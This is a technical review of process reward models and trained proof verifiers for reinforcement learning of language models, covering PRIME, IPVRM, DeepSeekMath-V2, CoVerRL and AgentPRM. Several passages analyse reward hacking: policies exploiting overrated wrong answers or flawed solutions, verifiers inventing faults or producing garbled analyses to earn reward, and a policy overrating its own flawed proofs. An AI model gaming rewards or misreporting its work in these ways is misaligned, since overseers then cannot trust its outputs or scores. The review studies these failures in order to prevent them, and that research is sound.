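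This limits what the accuracy curves can show, because the verifier already identifies which rollouts are right. A PRM is useful only if it adds information about where a solution succeeds or fails. The rescoring experiment supports this, since better accuracy on whole responses did not produce a better policy. The policy's faster learning is indirect evidence that the token scores carry useful information. But outcome labels constrain only the total of those scores, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* argues that this leaves each token's share poorly determined.

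Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the implicit PRM's token scores. PPO with the scores added to the reward averaged 39.4%, while subtracting their running sum from the outcome reward as a baseline gave 36.6%. Ordinary PPO averaged 35.8%. The implicit PRM is therefore more useful for rewarding tokens than for predicting how well a solution will turn out, which fits its poor calibration.

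The revised version of the paper also presents PRIME as a case of *potential-based reward shaping*. This technique rewards each action by the change in some measure of progress, and can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The token scores have the required form, since each is the change in the running sum. But the best policy is only guaranteed to stay the same if the running sum also finishes at the same value for every response, and here it finishes at r(y), which varies. Apart from the baselines and any discount, the policy maximises the outcome reward plus the learned reward. A wrong answer with a learned reward of 0.8 would therefore total 0.8, more than the 0.7 for a right answer with a learned reward of −0.3.

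Updating the PRM limits such cases. If the policy finds wrong answers that the PRM overrates, the verifier labels them 0 and the next PRM update lowers their reward. This works only for mistakes the verifier catches. A solution that reaches the correct answer of 28 through two cancelling errors gets a label of 1 every time, so updating teaches the PRM to favour it.

Cui and colleagues write that online updating fundamentally mitigates reward hacking, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Every policy in their main comparisons also received outcome rewards directly from the verifier, whereas the policies that Tiwari and colleagues drove to empty or flawed solutions were guided only by a fixed PRM. These experiments don't test whether an updated implicit PRM could guide a policy alone.

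### The choice of reference model and PRM size

Using the policy itself as the reference model could keep the running sum up to date as the policy changes. By the proof about the running sum, it would then be an exponential average over the current policy's continuations instead of the starting model's. Cui and colleagues tried this by taking the reference probabilities from the policy that had just generated the rollouts. Training rewards were similar with either reference model over about 350 steps.

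A moving reference model should reduce the part of distribution shift that comes from changes in prefix value, since the continuations in the formula then come from the current policy. It did not do noticeably better than the fixed one, which suggests that an outdated reference model is not a serious handicap here. The PRM's updates may already compensate, or the policy may not have moved far enough for the difference to show. The moving reference does save memory and computation, because the policy's probabilities are already available from sampling.

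A larger PRM did not help either. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. The PRM that matched the policy in size gave the best result, but the differences are too small to show that matching matters. A developer may therefore be able to save computation by using a smaller PRM.

### Base models and other model families

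Cui and colleagues also applied PRIME directly to base models, which have had no fine-tuning on worked solutions. Learning was fast at first. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy overtook Qwen's instruction-tuned version on mathematics within 32 steps, and a 32-billion-parameter model did the same within 16.

Both runs then levelled off early, at about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy's responses became too alike. This would weaken PRIME in particular, because it learns from contrasts between rollouts for the same problem. When all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, the filter removes the problem, and neither the policy nor the PRM learns from it. Updating the PRM cannot restore variety the policy has lost. The published curves for these runs include no outcome-only run for comparison, so they do not show how much of the fast start was due to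 the PRM.

PRIME improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, raising its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 steps. Generating rollouts takes up more of each step when responses are long, so the PRM added only about 18% to the training time. Cui and colleagues estimate that DeepScaleR, an earlier project with the same starting model and data, needed about three times as many steps to reach a similar training accuracy. This comparison is approximate because DeepScaleR's logs were incomplete and they had to read its progress off a published graph.

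Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, and all of it from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. The exception, an experiment on Rho-Math, compares PRIME with VinePPO, not with outcome rewards alone. When *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* re-ran PRIME, PRIME beat outcome-only GRPO on two Qwen3 models but fell slightly behind it on two Llama 3.2 models.

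## IPVRM: outcome labels applied to every partial solution

PRIME's loss leaves token scores poorly determined. To address this, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* proposes the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), whose loss applies the outcome label to every prefix. The paper also re-runs PRIME on newer models and compares several ways of updating a PRM online.

### Two ways to split the same total

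Take the two solutions to Maya's problem that share their first two steps and differ in the subtraction. An implicit PRM could score them in either of these ways:

| Step | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 × 2 = 10, total 22 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right ending: 50 − 22 = 28 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong ending: 50 − 22 = 38 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total for the right solution | 1.0 | 1.0 |
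| Total for the wrong solution | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both splits have a loss of 0.313 on each solution. In the wrong solution, the first split gives the lowest score to the false subtraction, while the second gives it to the notebook line, which is correct. Contrasting the two solutions doesn't rule out either split, because the PRM can lower a shared step's score by any amount and add that amount to both endings without changing the loss.

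A language model is not completely free in how it splits the reward among steps, since its probabilities for all possible continuations must add up to 1. By Yuan and colleagues' formula, the rewards of every possible ending would determine the running sum after each step. But training covers only the endings that the policy wrote, and the PRM's probabilities for the other endings can change to compensate for different splits. The split may then depend on whatever the network learns most easily, such as formatting that often accompanies right answers.

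*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this instability in practice. They updated an implicit PRM online while a policy tutored simulated students in mathematics. The scores of identical tokens kept changing between training steps, and high scores shifted among words such as "with" and "please". Sums over a whole turn of the conversation settled much sooner. That fits a loss that determines the total score better than how it is divided among tokens, although summing over many tokens also averages out ordinary noise.

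### Sensitivity to wording

The log ratio itself gives implicit reward models another weakness. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer that scores the language model's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss.

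In one test, the training data favoured responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both learned this preference perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

Razin and colleagues trace this to how an implicit model raises a response's score. It makes the response's tokens more probable, which lowers the probability of other words that could have appeared in the same places, and a paraphrase consists largely of such words. Rewarding "The change is 28 dollars" can therefore lower the score of "She gets 28 dollars back".

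They also tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. After training on mathematics, the explicit and implicit models both ranked about 97% of held-out pairs correctly. On a second mathematics dataset with differently worded solutions, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, about the same as guessing. But after training on general chat, the implicit models did better on mathematics and code, scoring 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit models.

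Implicit models can learn to recognise right answers without learning to produce them, so having to learn both probably doesn't explain why they do badly. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Their implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time without generating a single valid route.

These experiments used preferences between whole responses, not step scores. They still suggest updating an implicit PRM often, because a policy's wording can change during reinforcement learning even when the mathematics in its solutions does not. Labeling current rollouts adds the new wording to the PRM's training data. IPVRM changes the loss but keeps the log ratio, so it may also be sensitive to wording.

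### The same label at every prefix

IPVRM gives each prefix a score based on the average log ratio of its tokens:

v_t = (β/t) × Σ ln( π(y_i | earlier text) / π_ref(y_i | earlier text) ), summed over the first t tokens

It then compares the score of every prefix with the outcome of the whole rollout. The loss at token t is

−ln σ(v_t − m) if the final answer is right, and −ln(1 − σ(v_t + m)) if it is wrong

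where σ is the sigmoid function and m is a margin. The loss for the rollout is the average over its tokens. Dividing by t keeps long prefixes from getting extreme scores merely because they contain more tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* sets β to 10, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary implicit PRM, but the division offsets much of the difference. At the 200th token, each log ratio counts 10/200 = 0.05.

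This loss gives different values for the two splits of Maya's scores. In this example, each step is one token and m is 0. The notebook line appears in one right and one wrong solution, so its combined loss is lowest at a score of 0, which predicts a 50% chance of success. The first split's score of 0.2 gives a combined loss of 1.396, close to the minimum of 1.386, while the second split's −0.8 gives 1.542. The two splits have equal losses on the later prefixes. Further training would move the scores of both shared steps towards 0, leaving the subtraction's score to account for the outcome.

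Each label estimates the value of a prefix from one random continuation, the rest of the rollout. The correct notebook line is therefore labelled 0 because of a later subtraction error. That would be a mistake if the label stood for correctness, but as an estimate of prefix value the label is right on average, like the token-by-token labels of Lightman and colleagues' ORM. If the policy recovers from a false step, the label of 1 means only that this continuation succeeded.

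The labelling is equivalent to Math-Shepherd's with one continuation per step instead of eight, and it needs no extra generation because the rollout already exists. The labels are noisier, however. For a prefix value of 0.75, one label has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of eight has 0.15. All the labels along a rollout also depend on the same ending, so a thousand labelled prefixes from one solution contain much less information than a thousand separate continuations.

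### What the margin does to probabilities

With m = 0, the loss is lowest when the prediction σ(v_t) equals the share of rollouts through the prefix that succeed. A positive margin pushes scores in successful rollouts above m and scores in failed ones below −m. Most prefixes have both kinds of continuation, so the larger group largely determines the result. Setting the gradient to zero gives the following predictions:

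| Share of rollouts that succeed | Prediction with no margin | Prediction with m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.987 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.997 |

The margin separates promising prefixes from unpromising ones, but its predictions are no longer probabilities. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.60 barely changes the prediction, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 reverses the prediction.

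The choice of training data also affects calibration. Before reinforcement learning, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* samples five solutions per problem, drops the problems on which all five succeed or all five fail, and keeps one right and one wrong solution for each remaining problem. Half the labels for each problem are therefore 1, whether the policy solves it one time in five or four times in five.

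For Qwen3-0.6B, a margin of 5 raised the PRM's score on ProcessBench from 37.0 to 39.1 and its accuracy at choosing answers from 26.1% to 28.1%. A margin of 10 brought no further gain. The ordinary implicit PRM scored 25.4 on ProcessBench, so most of IPVRM's improvement there did not depend on the margin.

### Locating errors and choosing answers

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* compared the two losses on four language models. The answer-choice columns average the results of picking one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions on two mathematics benchmarks.

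| Language model | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Answer choice, implicit PRM | Answer choice, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |

IPVRM helped much more with locating errors than with choosing answers. This supports the argument about splits, because choosing an answer requires only a good total, while locating an error requires a good share for each step. Another possible explanation is that IPVRM works better when the format changes. The candidate answers came from the same policy as the training data, whereas ProcessBench's solutions have a different format.

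The gain on ProcessBench was smallest for the largest model. Even IPVRM's best score, 45.6, is far below the 73.5 that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached with filtered step labels.

The results also depend on how each step is scored. Those in the table use only the log ratios of the tokens in the current step. Using the running sum of log ratios instead lowers IPVRM from 39.1 to 32.1 on Qwen3-0.6B and the implicit PRM from 25.4 to 23.8. The running sum is closer to the prefix value that IPVRM learns, but a prefix with no errors can still have a low value because the problem is hard.

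*The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues against value labels for that reason and tries to learn correctness from outcome labels instead. Its PRM predicts the probability p_t that each prefix already contains an error. Training compares the outcome with a weighted average of these predictions. The weight of prefix t is proportional to e^(p_t/α), so the prefixes with the highest predictions count most. A small α moves the average towards the highest prediction.

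Using only the highest prediction failed in preliminary experiments because the PRM soon gave meaningful predictions only for the last prefix, which contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the outcome. The weighted average prevents this by giving every prefix some influence. The method assumes that a right answer means every step was right, so it would still treat two cancelling errors as correct steps. But correctness does not depend on the policy, so these predictions should need less updating than prefix values. The experiments cover error location and answer selection, not reinforcement learning.

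### Online updates with unbalanced labels

During reinforcement learning, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* retrains IPVRM on the policy's current rollouts. It again uses only problems whose rollouts include both right and wrong answers, but one kind may still greatly outnumber the other. It corrects for this imbalance in two ways, both based on μ, the share of a problem's rollouts that are right.

The first adds ln(μ/(1 − μ)) to each score inside the loss. The second multiplies the loss by 1 − μ for each correct rollout and by μ for each incorrect one.

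Suppose nine of ten rollouts for a problem are right. The first correction adds ln 9 = 2.20, so without a margin, a prefix with a score of 0 counts as a prediction of 0.9, the policy's average on this problem. A wrong answer then changes the PRM much more than another right one does. The second correction gives each right rollout a weight of 0.1 and the wrong one a weight of 0.9, so the nine right rollouts together count as much as the wrong one.

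The next table shows how strongly the ten rollouts push the score of such a prefix up or down. Each number is the absolute value of either the summed gradients from the nine correct rollouts or the gradient from the incorrect one.

| Corrections | Up, no margin | Down, no margin | Up, m = 5 | Down, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 0.50 | 8.94 | 0.99 |
| Shifted scores | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.49 | 1.00 |
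| Weights | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Without corrections, the right rollouts dominate and the PRM mostly learns to raise every score. With no margin, either correction restores the balance, and using both overcorrects. With the margin of 5 that the method actually uses, the weights do nearly all the balancing. (The experiments use four rollouts per problem, so the most uneven split is three to one.)

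Updating the PRM with neither correction made it collapse and do worse than a frozen PRM in the Llama-3.2-1B test mentioned earlier. Either correction alone prevented the collapse, and both together worked best. The arithmetic above does not explain why shifting the scores was enough by itself.

Uncorrected updates are not always so harmful. PRIME's loss has neither correction, yet its PRM became more accurate during training. One difference is the PRM's learning rate, which was twice the policy's in PRIME and more than three times the policy's in IPVRM.

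The way the PRM was updated also mattered more than the new loss in the one experiment that separates them. On Qwen3-0.6B, with the same method for training the policy, replacing the implicit PRM with IPVRM raised average accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%, and adding the two corrections raised it to 16.7%. That experiment had no frozen PRM, and the Llama results for a frozen PRM are training curves, not test scores. The evidence that balanced updating beats no updating therefore comes from one small model.

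### PRIME on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trained policies from the same four language models and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. The baseline, GRPO, used only outcome rewards.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 28.7% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| GRPO, outcome rewards only | 14.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
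| PRIME | 15.2% | 34.4% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

PRIME beat outcome-only training by 0.7 and 0.9 points on the Qwen models but trailed it by 0.3 and 0.6 points on the Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly lower after PRIME training than before. Cui and colleagues had reported gains of 1.7 to 3.6 points on a Qwen2.5 model, so PRIME's benefit may depend heavily on the model or the training setup.

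PRIME computes its advantages with RLOO, its usual algorithm, so the comparison with GRPO changes the algorithm as well as the rewards. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of token rewards. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole policy, to save memory. Differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

A comparison within GRPO keeps the algorithm the same. On Qwen3-0.6B, adding the ordinary implicit PRM lowered the average from 14.5% to 13.3%, while adding IPVRM raised it to 16.3%. On Llama-3.2-3B, IPVRM averaged only 0.1 points more than outcome rewards, and it scored lower on the MATH sample (26.9% against 29.8%).

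The last row of the table adds Distribution-Level RL (DistRL), which also updates the policy on likely tokens that it did not sample. Suppose the policy has written "50 − 22 =" and gives 28 a probability of 0.6 and 38 a probability of 0.3. Ordinary training updates the policy only on the number it samples, while DistRL uses the PRM's scores to update it on both. DistRL includes every token with a probability of at least 0.1, an average of 1.33 tokens per position. It needs no extra rollouts because one pass through the PRM scores the whole vocabulary.

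DistRL raised the averages by another 0.1 to 1.4 points, but its token scores are poor predictors of success. To test them, the researchers stopped solutions at random points, took the five most likely next tokens and had the policy complete the solution once from each. Over 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's score and the outcome was 0.02. One token seldom decides whether a solution succeeds, and a single continuation is a noisy measure, so even a good scorer might do badly on this test. Still, the result does not support treating the scores as accurate credit for individual tokens. The value of the whole prefix predicted success better, with an AUC of 0.64, meaning that a successful branch had a 64% chance of scoring higher than a failed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

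The choice of reference model mattered more than it did for PRIME. Using the policy that generated the current rollouts, instead of the fixed starting model, raised DistRL's average from 15.2% to 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% on Llama-3.2-1B. The argument for updating the reference is that a fixed one gives increasingly erratic value estimates as the policy moves away from it.

OREAL, a 2025 method, also trains a token-level scorer on outcome labels, but uses it to identify the important tokens in a solution for the policy to learn from. If such a scorer were trained only with a loss on the total, the objection to PRIME's scorer would also apply to it. OREAL brought a 7-billion-parameter policy to 94.0% on a 500-problem MATH sample, matching 32-billion-parameter models. The starting model and the choice of training problems also mattered, so this result does not isolate the scorer's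 contribution.

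## DeepSeekMath-V2: human-graded proofs and a retrained verifier

PRIME and IPVRM take their labels from final answers, but a proof has no final answer to check. Suppose the task is to prove that a customer can spend any whole number of dollars from 2 upwards exactly, on 3-dollar notebooks and 2-dollar pens. A sound proof shows that the customer can spend an even amount on pens alone, and an odd amount by buying one notebook and spending the rest on pens. A bad proof lists ways to spend 2 to 10 dollars and concludes that the pattern continues. Both end with the same true statement, so a program that compares endings can't tell them apart. Unless the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a person or a trained grader has to judge the reasoning.

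*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade proofs using experts' marks, used its grades to reward a policy that writes proofs, and retrained the grader as the policy improved. In this section, "verifier" means a trained grader of this kind.

### Scores, faults and invented faults

The project began with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A general reasoning model wrote candidate proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

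- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The proof by pattern would get 0. The two-case proof might get 0.5 if it omitted the reason an odd amount leaves an even remainder after one notebook.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score s′. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. If the analysis has the required format, the reward is

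1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

A verifier can earn the full reward even if its criticism of a proof is false. For example, it could give the proof by pattern a 0 on the false grounds that nobody can spend exactly 5 dollars. To discourage this, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults an analysis reports exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

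On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this rise also supplied the reward, so part of the rise may be due to over-optimisation.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a verifier for university-level proofs, using a meta-verifier that compares each of the verifier's analyses with an expert's. The verifier rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs when it was rewarded only for its verdict, and 72.1% when it was also rewarded for its reasons. The gain is small, amounting to fewer than five of the 94 proofs in the test.

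Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofVerifier* that rewarding only the verdict can also destabilise training. A random verdict is right about half the time, so some garbled analyses earn a reward and the verifier learns to write more of them. In the collapses they inspected, severe degradation often followed the first visible signs within 5 to 10 steps. They used another language model to identify repetitive or incoherent analyses and withheld the reward from those.

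DeepSeek instructs its meta-verifier to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. The meta-verifier therefore discourages invented faults but not missed ones. Only the score reward penalises a missed fault, and that requires a correct label.

### How this differs from training a PRM

The verifier gives one score to a whole proof. The policy trains with GRPO, so every token in the proof gets the same advantage, and a late gap lowers the advantage of a sound opening line too. The verifier's analysis may locate the gap, but the reward uses only the score.

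Grading the whole proof avoids one difficulty with step labels. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first mistake, but in a long proof the first mistake may be easy to repair while a later one ruins the argument. For this reason, Kong and colleagues had their experts read every proof to the end and mark fatal and recoverable errors separately.

The training objective also makes the verifier's score a verdict rather than a probability. Suppose 60% of experts would give a proof 1 and 40% would give it 0. Binary cross-entropy would move a PRM's prediction towards 0.6. Under DeepSeek's reward, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would earn average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the verifier would do best by always answering 1.

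### From human labels to automatic ones

Shao and colleagues updated the verifier in rounds. In each round, they trained the verifier first, then started the policy from a copy of it and trained the policy to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined the skills of verifying and writing proofs.

The policy also had to grade its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the self-assessment, which had to match the verifier's score and satisfy the meta-verifier. If the self-assessment passes the meta-verifier's check, the rewards are:

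| Verifier's score | Policy's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure pays more than hiding it, but fixing the proof pays most.

As the policy improved, its remaining errors became subtler, and a single reading by the verifier could miss them. These proofs were the most useful new training data, but also the slowest for people to grade. At first, experts graded them with help from several verifier analyses, which pointed out possible faults. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely:

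1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. Any other proof is discarded or sent to an expert.

The procedure relies on two facts: repeated reading catches more faults, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If one analysis has a 20% chance of catching a certain error, eight independent analyses would all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 would all miss it less than once in a million. But repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound proof, 64 analyses produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time, so the procedure needs the meta-verifier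 to check reported faults.

The calculation assumes that the analyses fail independently. If the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of error, every analysis will miss it, the proof will get a 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept such proofs.

Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't report the agreement rate or the values of n, m and k. Yang and colleagues measured agreement for a related method. They kept a label only if all five judgements from three language models agreed, then had people check samples from 30 sets of proofs, grouped by source, prompt and the model that wrote them. Twelve sets failed the check. In the 18 that passed, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. Unanimous model judgements can therefore be unreliable on some kinds of proof, and human checks were needed to identify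 which kinds.

Training on harder proofs can also skew a verifier, because most of them are wrong. Kong and colleagues measured this by adding one change at a time to the verifier they had trained with the meta-verifier's reward:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert labels on hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
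| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepts only if all eight readings do | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Training on the extra labels alone made the verifier reject more proofs, both correct and incorrect. Adding proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions corrected this bias.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* has no comparable breakdown. Shao and colleagues did not train a policy against a verifier frozen after the first iteration, so their results do not show how much retraining the verifier contributed. Retraining also makes scores from different iterations hard to compare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that recording verifier versions matters more when the generator and verifier develop together.

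### Competition results and later systems

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used these checks to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results, and the scores, published in November 2025, reflect this search as well as the training. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

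DeepSeek reused the dataset and reward method in December 2025 for V3.2-Speciale (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applied the search procedure to a 30-billion-parameter model. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method, partly because DeepSeek's pipeline is expensive and requires human judgement at several stages. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then used reinforcement learning with a fixed grader. The grader followed a separate marking scheme for each problem, so it did not have to infer what a solution needed. The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% with a much longer search.

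In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's reward but left out the self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved the first perfect AI scores at the same contest, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026).

The system still made errors despite repeated checking. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements from two versions of the model gave full marks. In a test on 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the flawed proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues preferred that balance because accepting a flawed proof ends the search. Three versions of the model gave one accepted proof full marks in all 24 of their judgements, but the proof used an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

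The 1.1% may also be too low, because a jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct. At the IMO, both this jury and the system's own verifier overrated the system's solutions to Problems 3 and 6, which official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. Having the same models grade the proofs more times would not remove it, and adding models from other companies may not either.

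### CoVerRL: labels from a majority vote

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one language model as both solver and verifier, without human marks or known answers. Their method needs problems with short final answers, so it can't replace DeepSeek's for proofs. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks up to eight of the solutions with that answer, and the problem stays in training only if the model approves more than half of those it checks.

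The same vote provides the labels for training the verifier. Solutions with the majority answer are labeled correct, and a solution with the rarest answer is labeled incorrect. The model also learns to revise solutions it has rejected.

The baseline, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), rewards agreement with the majority and has no verifier. When the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers still correctly get no reward, so TTRL works better than expected from the accuracy of its labels. But training makes the answers more alike, which removes this protection. On the smallest model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. With CoVerRL, it stayed above 90%, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%.

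The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Model | TTRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Pan and colleagues also compared training with and without verifier updates, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* did not do. When they stopped training Qwen3-1.7B in the verifier role, its first-attempt accuracy fell from 36.9% to 33.4%, almost the same as with TTRL, and revision no longer helped. This supports updating the verifier, although the change also removed a training task that may improve problem-solving directly.

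Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples mattered here too. A related method that used majority-vote labels without this balance collapsed on the Llama model. Its verifier came to reject nearly every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. That method also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

The greater danger is that the solver and verifier share an error. Suppose 28 of the 32 solutions to Maya's problem end in 38 and four end in the correct answer, 28. The majority vote labels 38 correct. If the verifier approves that label, the solver learns to answer 38, and the verifier learns to accept 38 and reject 28. By the end of training on Qwen3-1.7B, the verifier filtered out only about half of the wrong majority answers, along with about 5% of the right ones. If the majority is right on 75% of problems, about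 15% of the labels that pass such a filter are wrong.

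## AgentPRM and iStar: tasks with many turns

A policy can write Maya's whole solution without waiting for a reply. To buy her notebooks on a shopping website, it has to search, read the results, open a product, choose a size and click "buy". A language model that acts in an environment like this is an *agent*. In each step, or *turn*, the agent reasons and takes one action, and then the environment replies, for example with a page of search results. The outcome label records whether the agent bought the right product.

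Step labels are harder to get in tasks with many turns. Monte Carlo labelling goes back to a partial solution and samples several continuations, but an agent can't always go back. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. The environment's replies can also be partly random, so the same actions may lead to different results. Rollouts are slow too, because the agent has to wait for the environment at every turn.

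### AgentPRM: three rounds of a household game

AgentPRM, the method in Choudhury's *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, runs each task many times from the start instead of going back to an earlier turn. It repeats three stages.

First, the current policy collects rollouts, and a program records every action a together with the history s before it. The action's target value is the average, over all rollouts that pass through that point, of

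Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, summed over the turns k from t to the end

Here t is the turn of the action, r_k is the reward at turn k (usually 0 until the task ends) and γ is a discount that favours quick success. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent opens the same cupboard in four rollouts, three of which succeed five turns later. The target for that action is 0.75 × 0.95⁵ = 0.58.

Next, the PRM learns to predict these targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With Q̂ as the target and Q as the prediction, the loss is binary cross-entropy with a soft label:

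L = −[ Q̂ ln Q(s, a) + (1 − Q̂) ln(1 − Q(s, a)) ]

Finally, the policy is trained to maximise Q(s, a) minus a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. The penalty keeps the new policy close to the behaviour the PRM was trained on, because the previous policy produced that training data. In practice, the policy writes two responses to a recorded history, the PRM ranks them, and DPO makes the higher-ranked one more likely. This stage doesn't use the environment, which saves time but means no new outcomes can correct the PRM.

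Choudhury tested AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the PRM were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows the results when a PRM picks the best of 16 responses at every turn.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with a PRM choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 67.9% |
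| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The third round's gain amounts to three of the 134 test games. The amount of training data is unclear because Choudhury gives 10,000 rollouts per round in one place and 70,000 in another for what appear to be the same policies.

Success levelled off in each round, then rose again with the next PRM. Choudhury attributes the plateaus to over-optimisation, but that can't fully explain the first plateau. With the same PRM and starting policy, success reached 82% when half the training histories came from an expert's games, and 84% when the prompt encouraged the agent to explore. The PRM could therefore still improve the policy if training covered better situations or more varied actions. Each new round also supplies new histories and resets the penalty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect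 of retraining the PRM.

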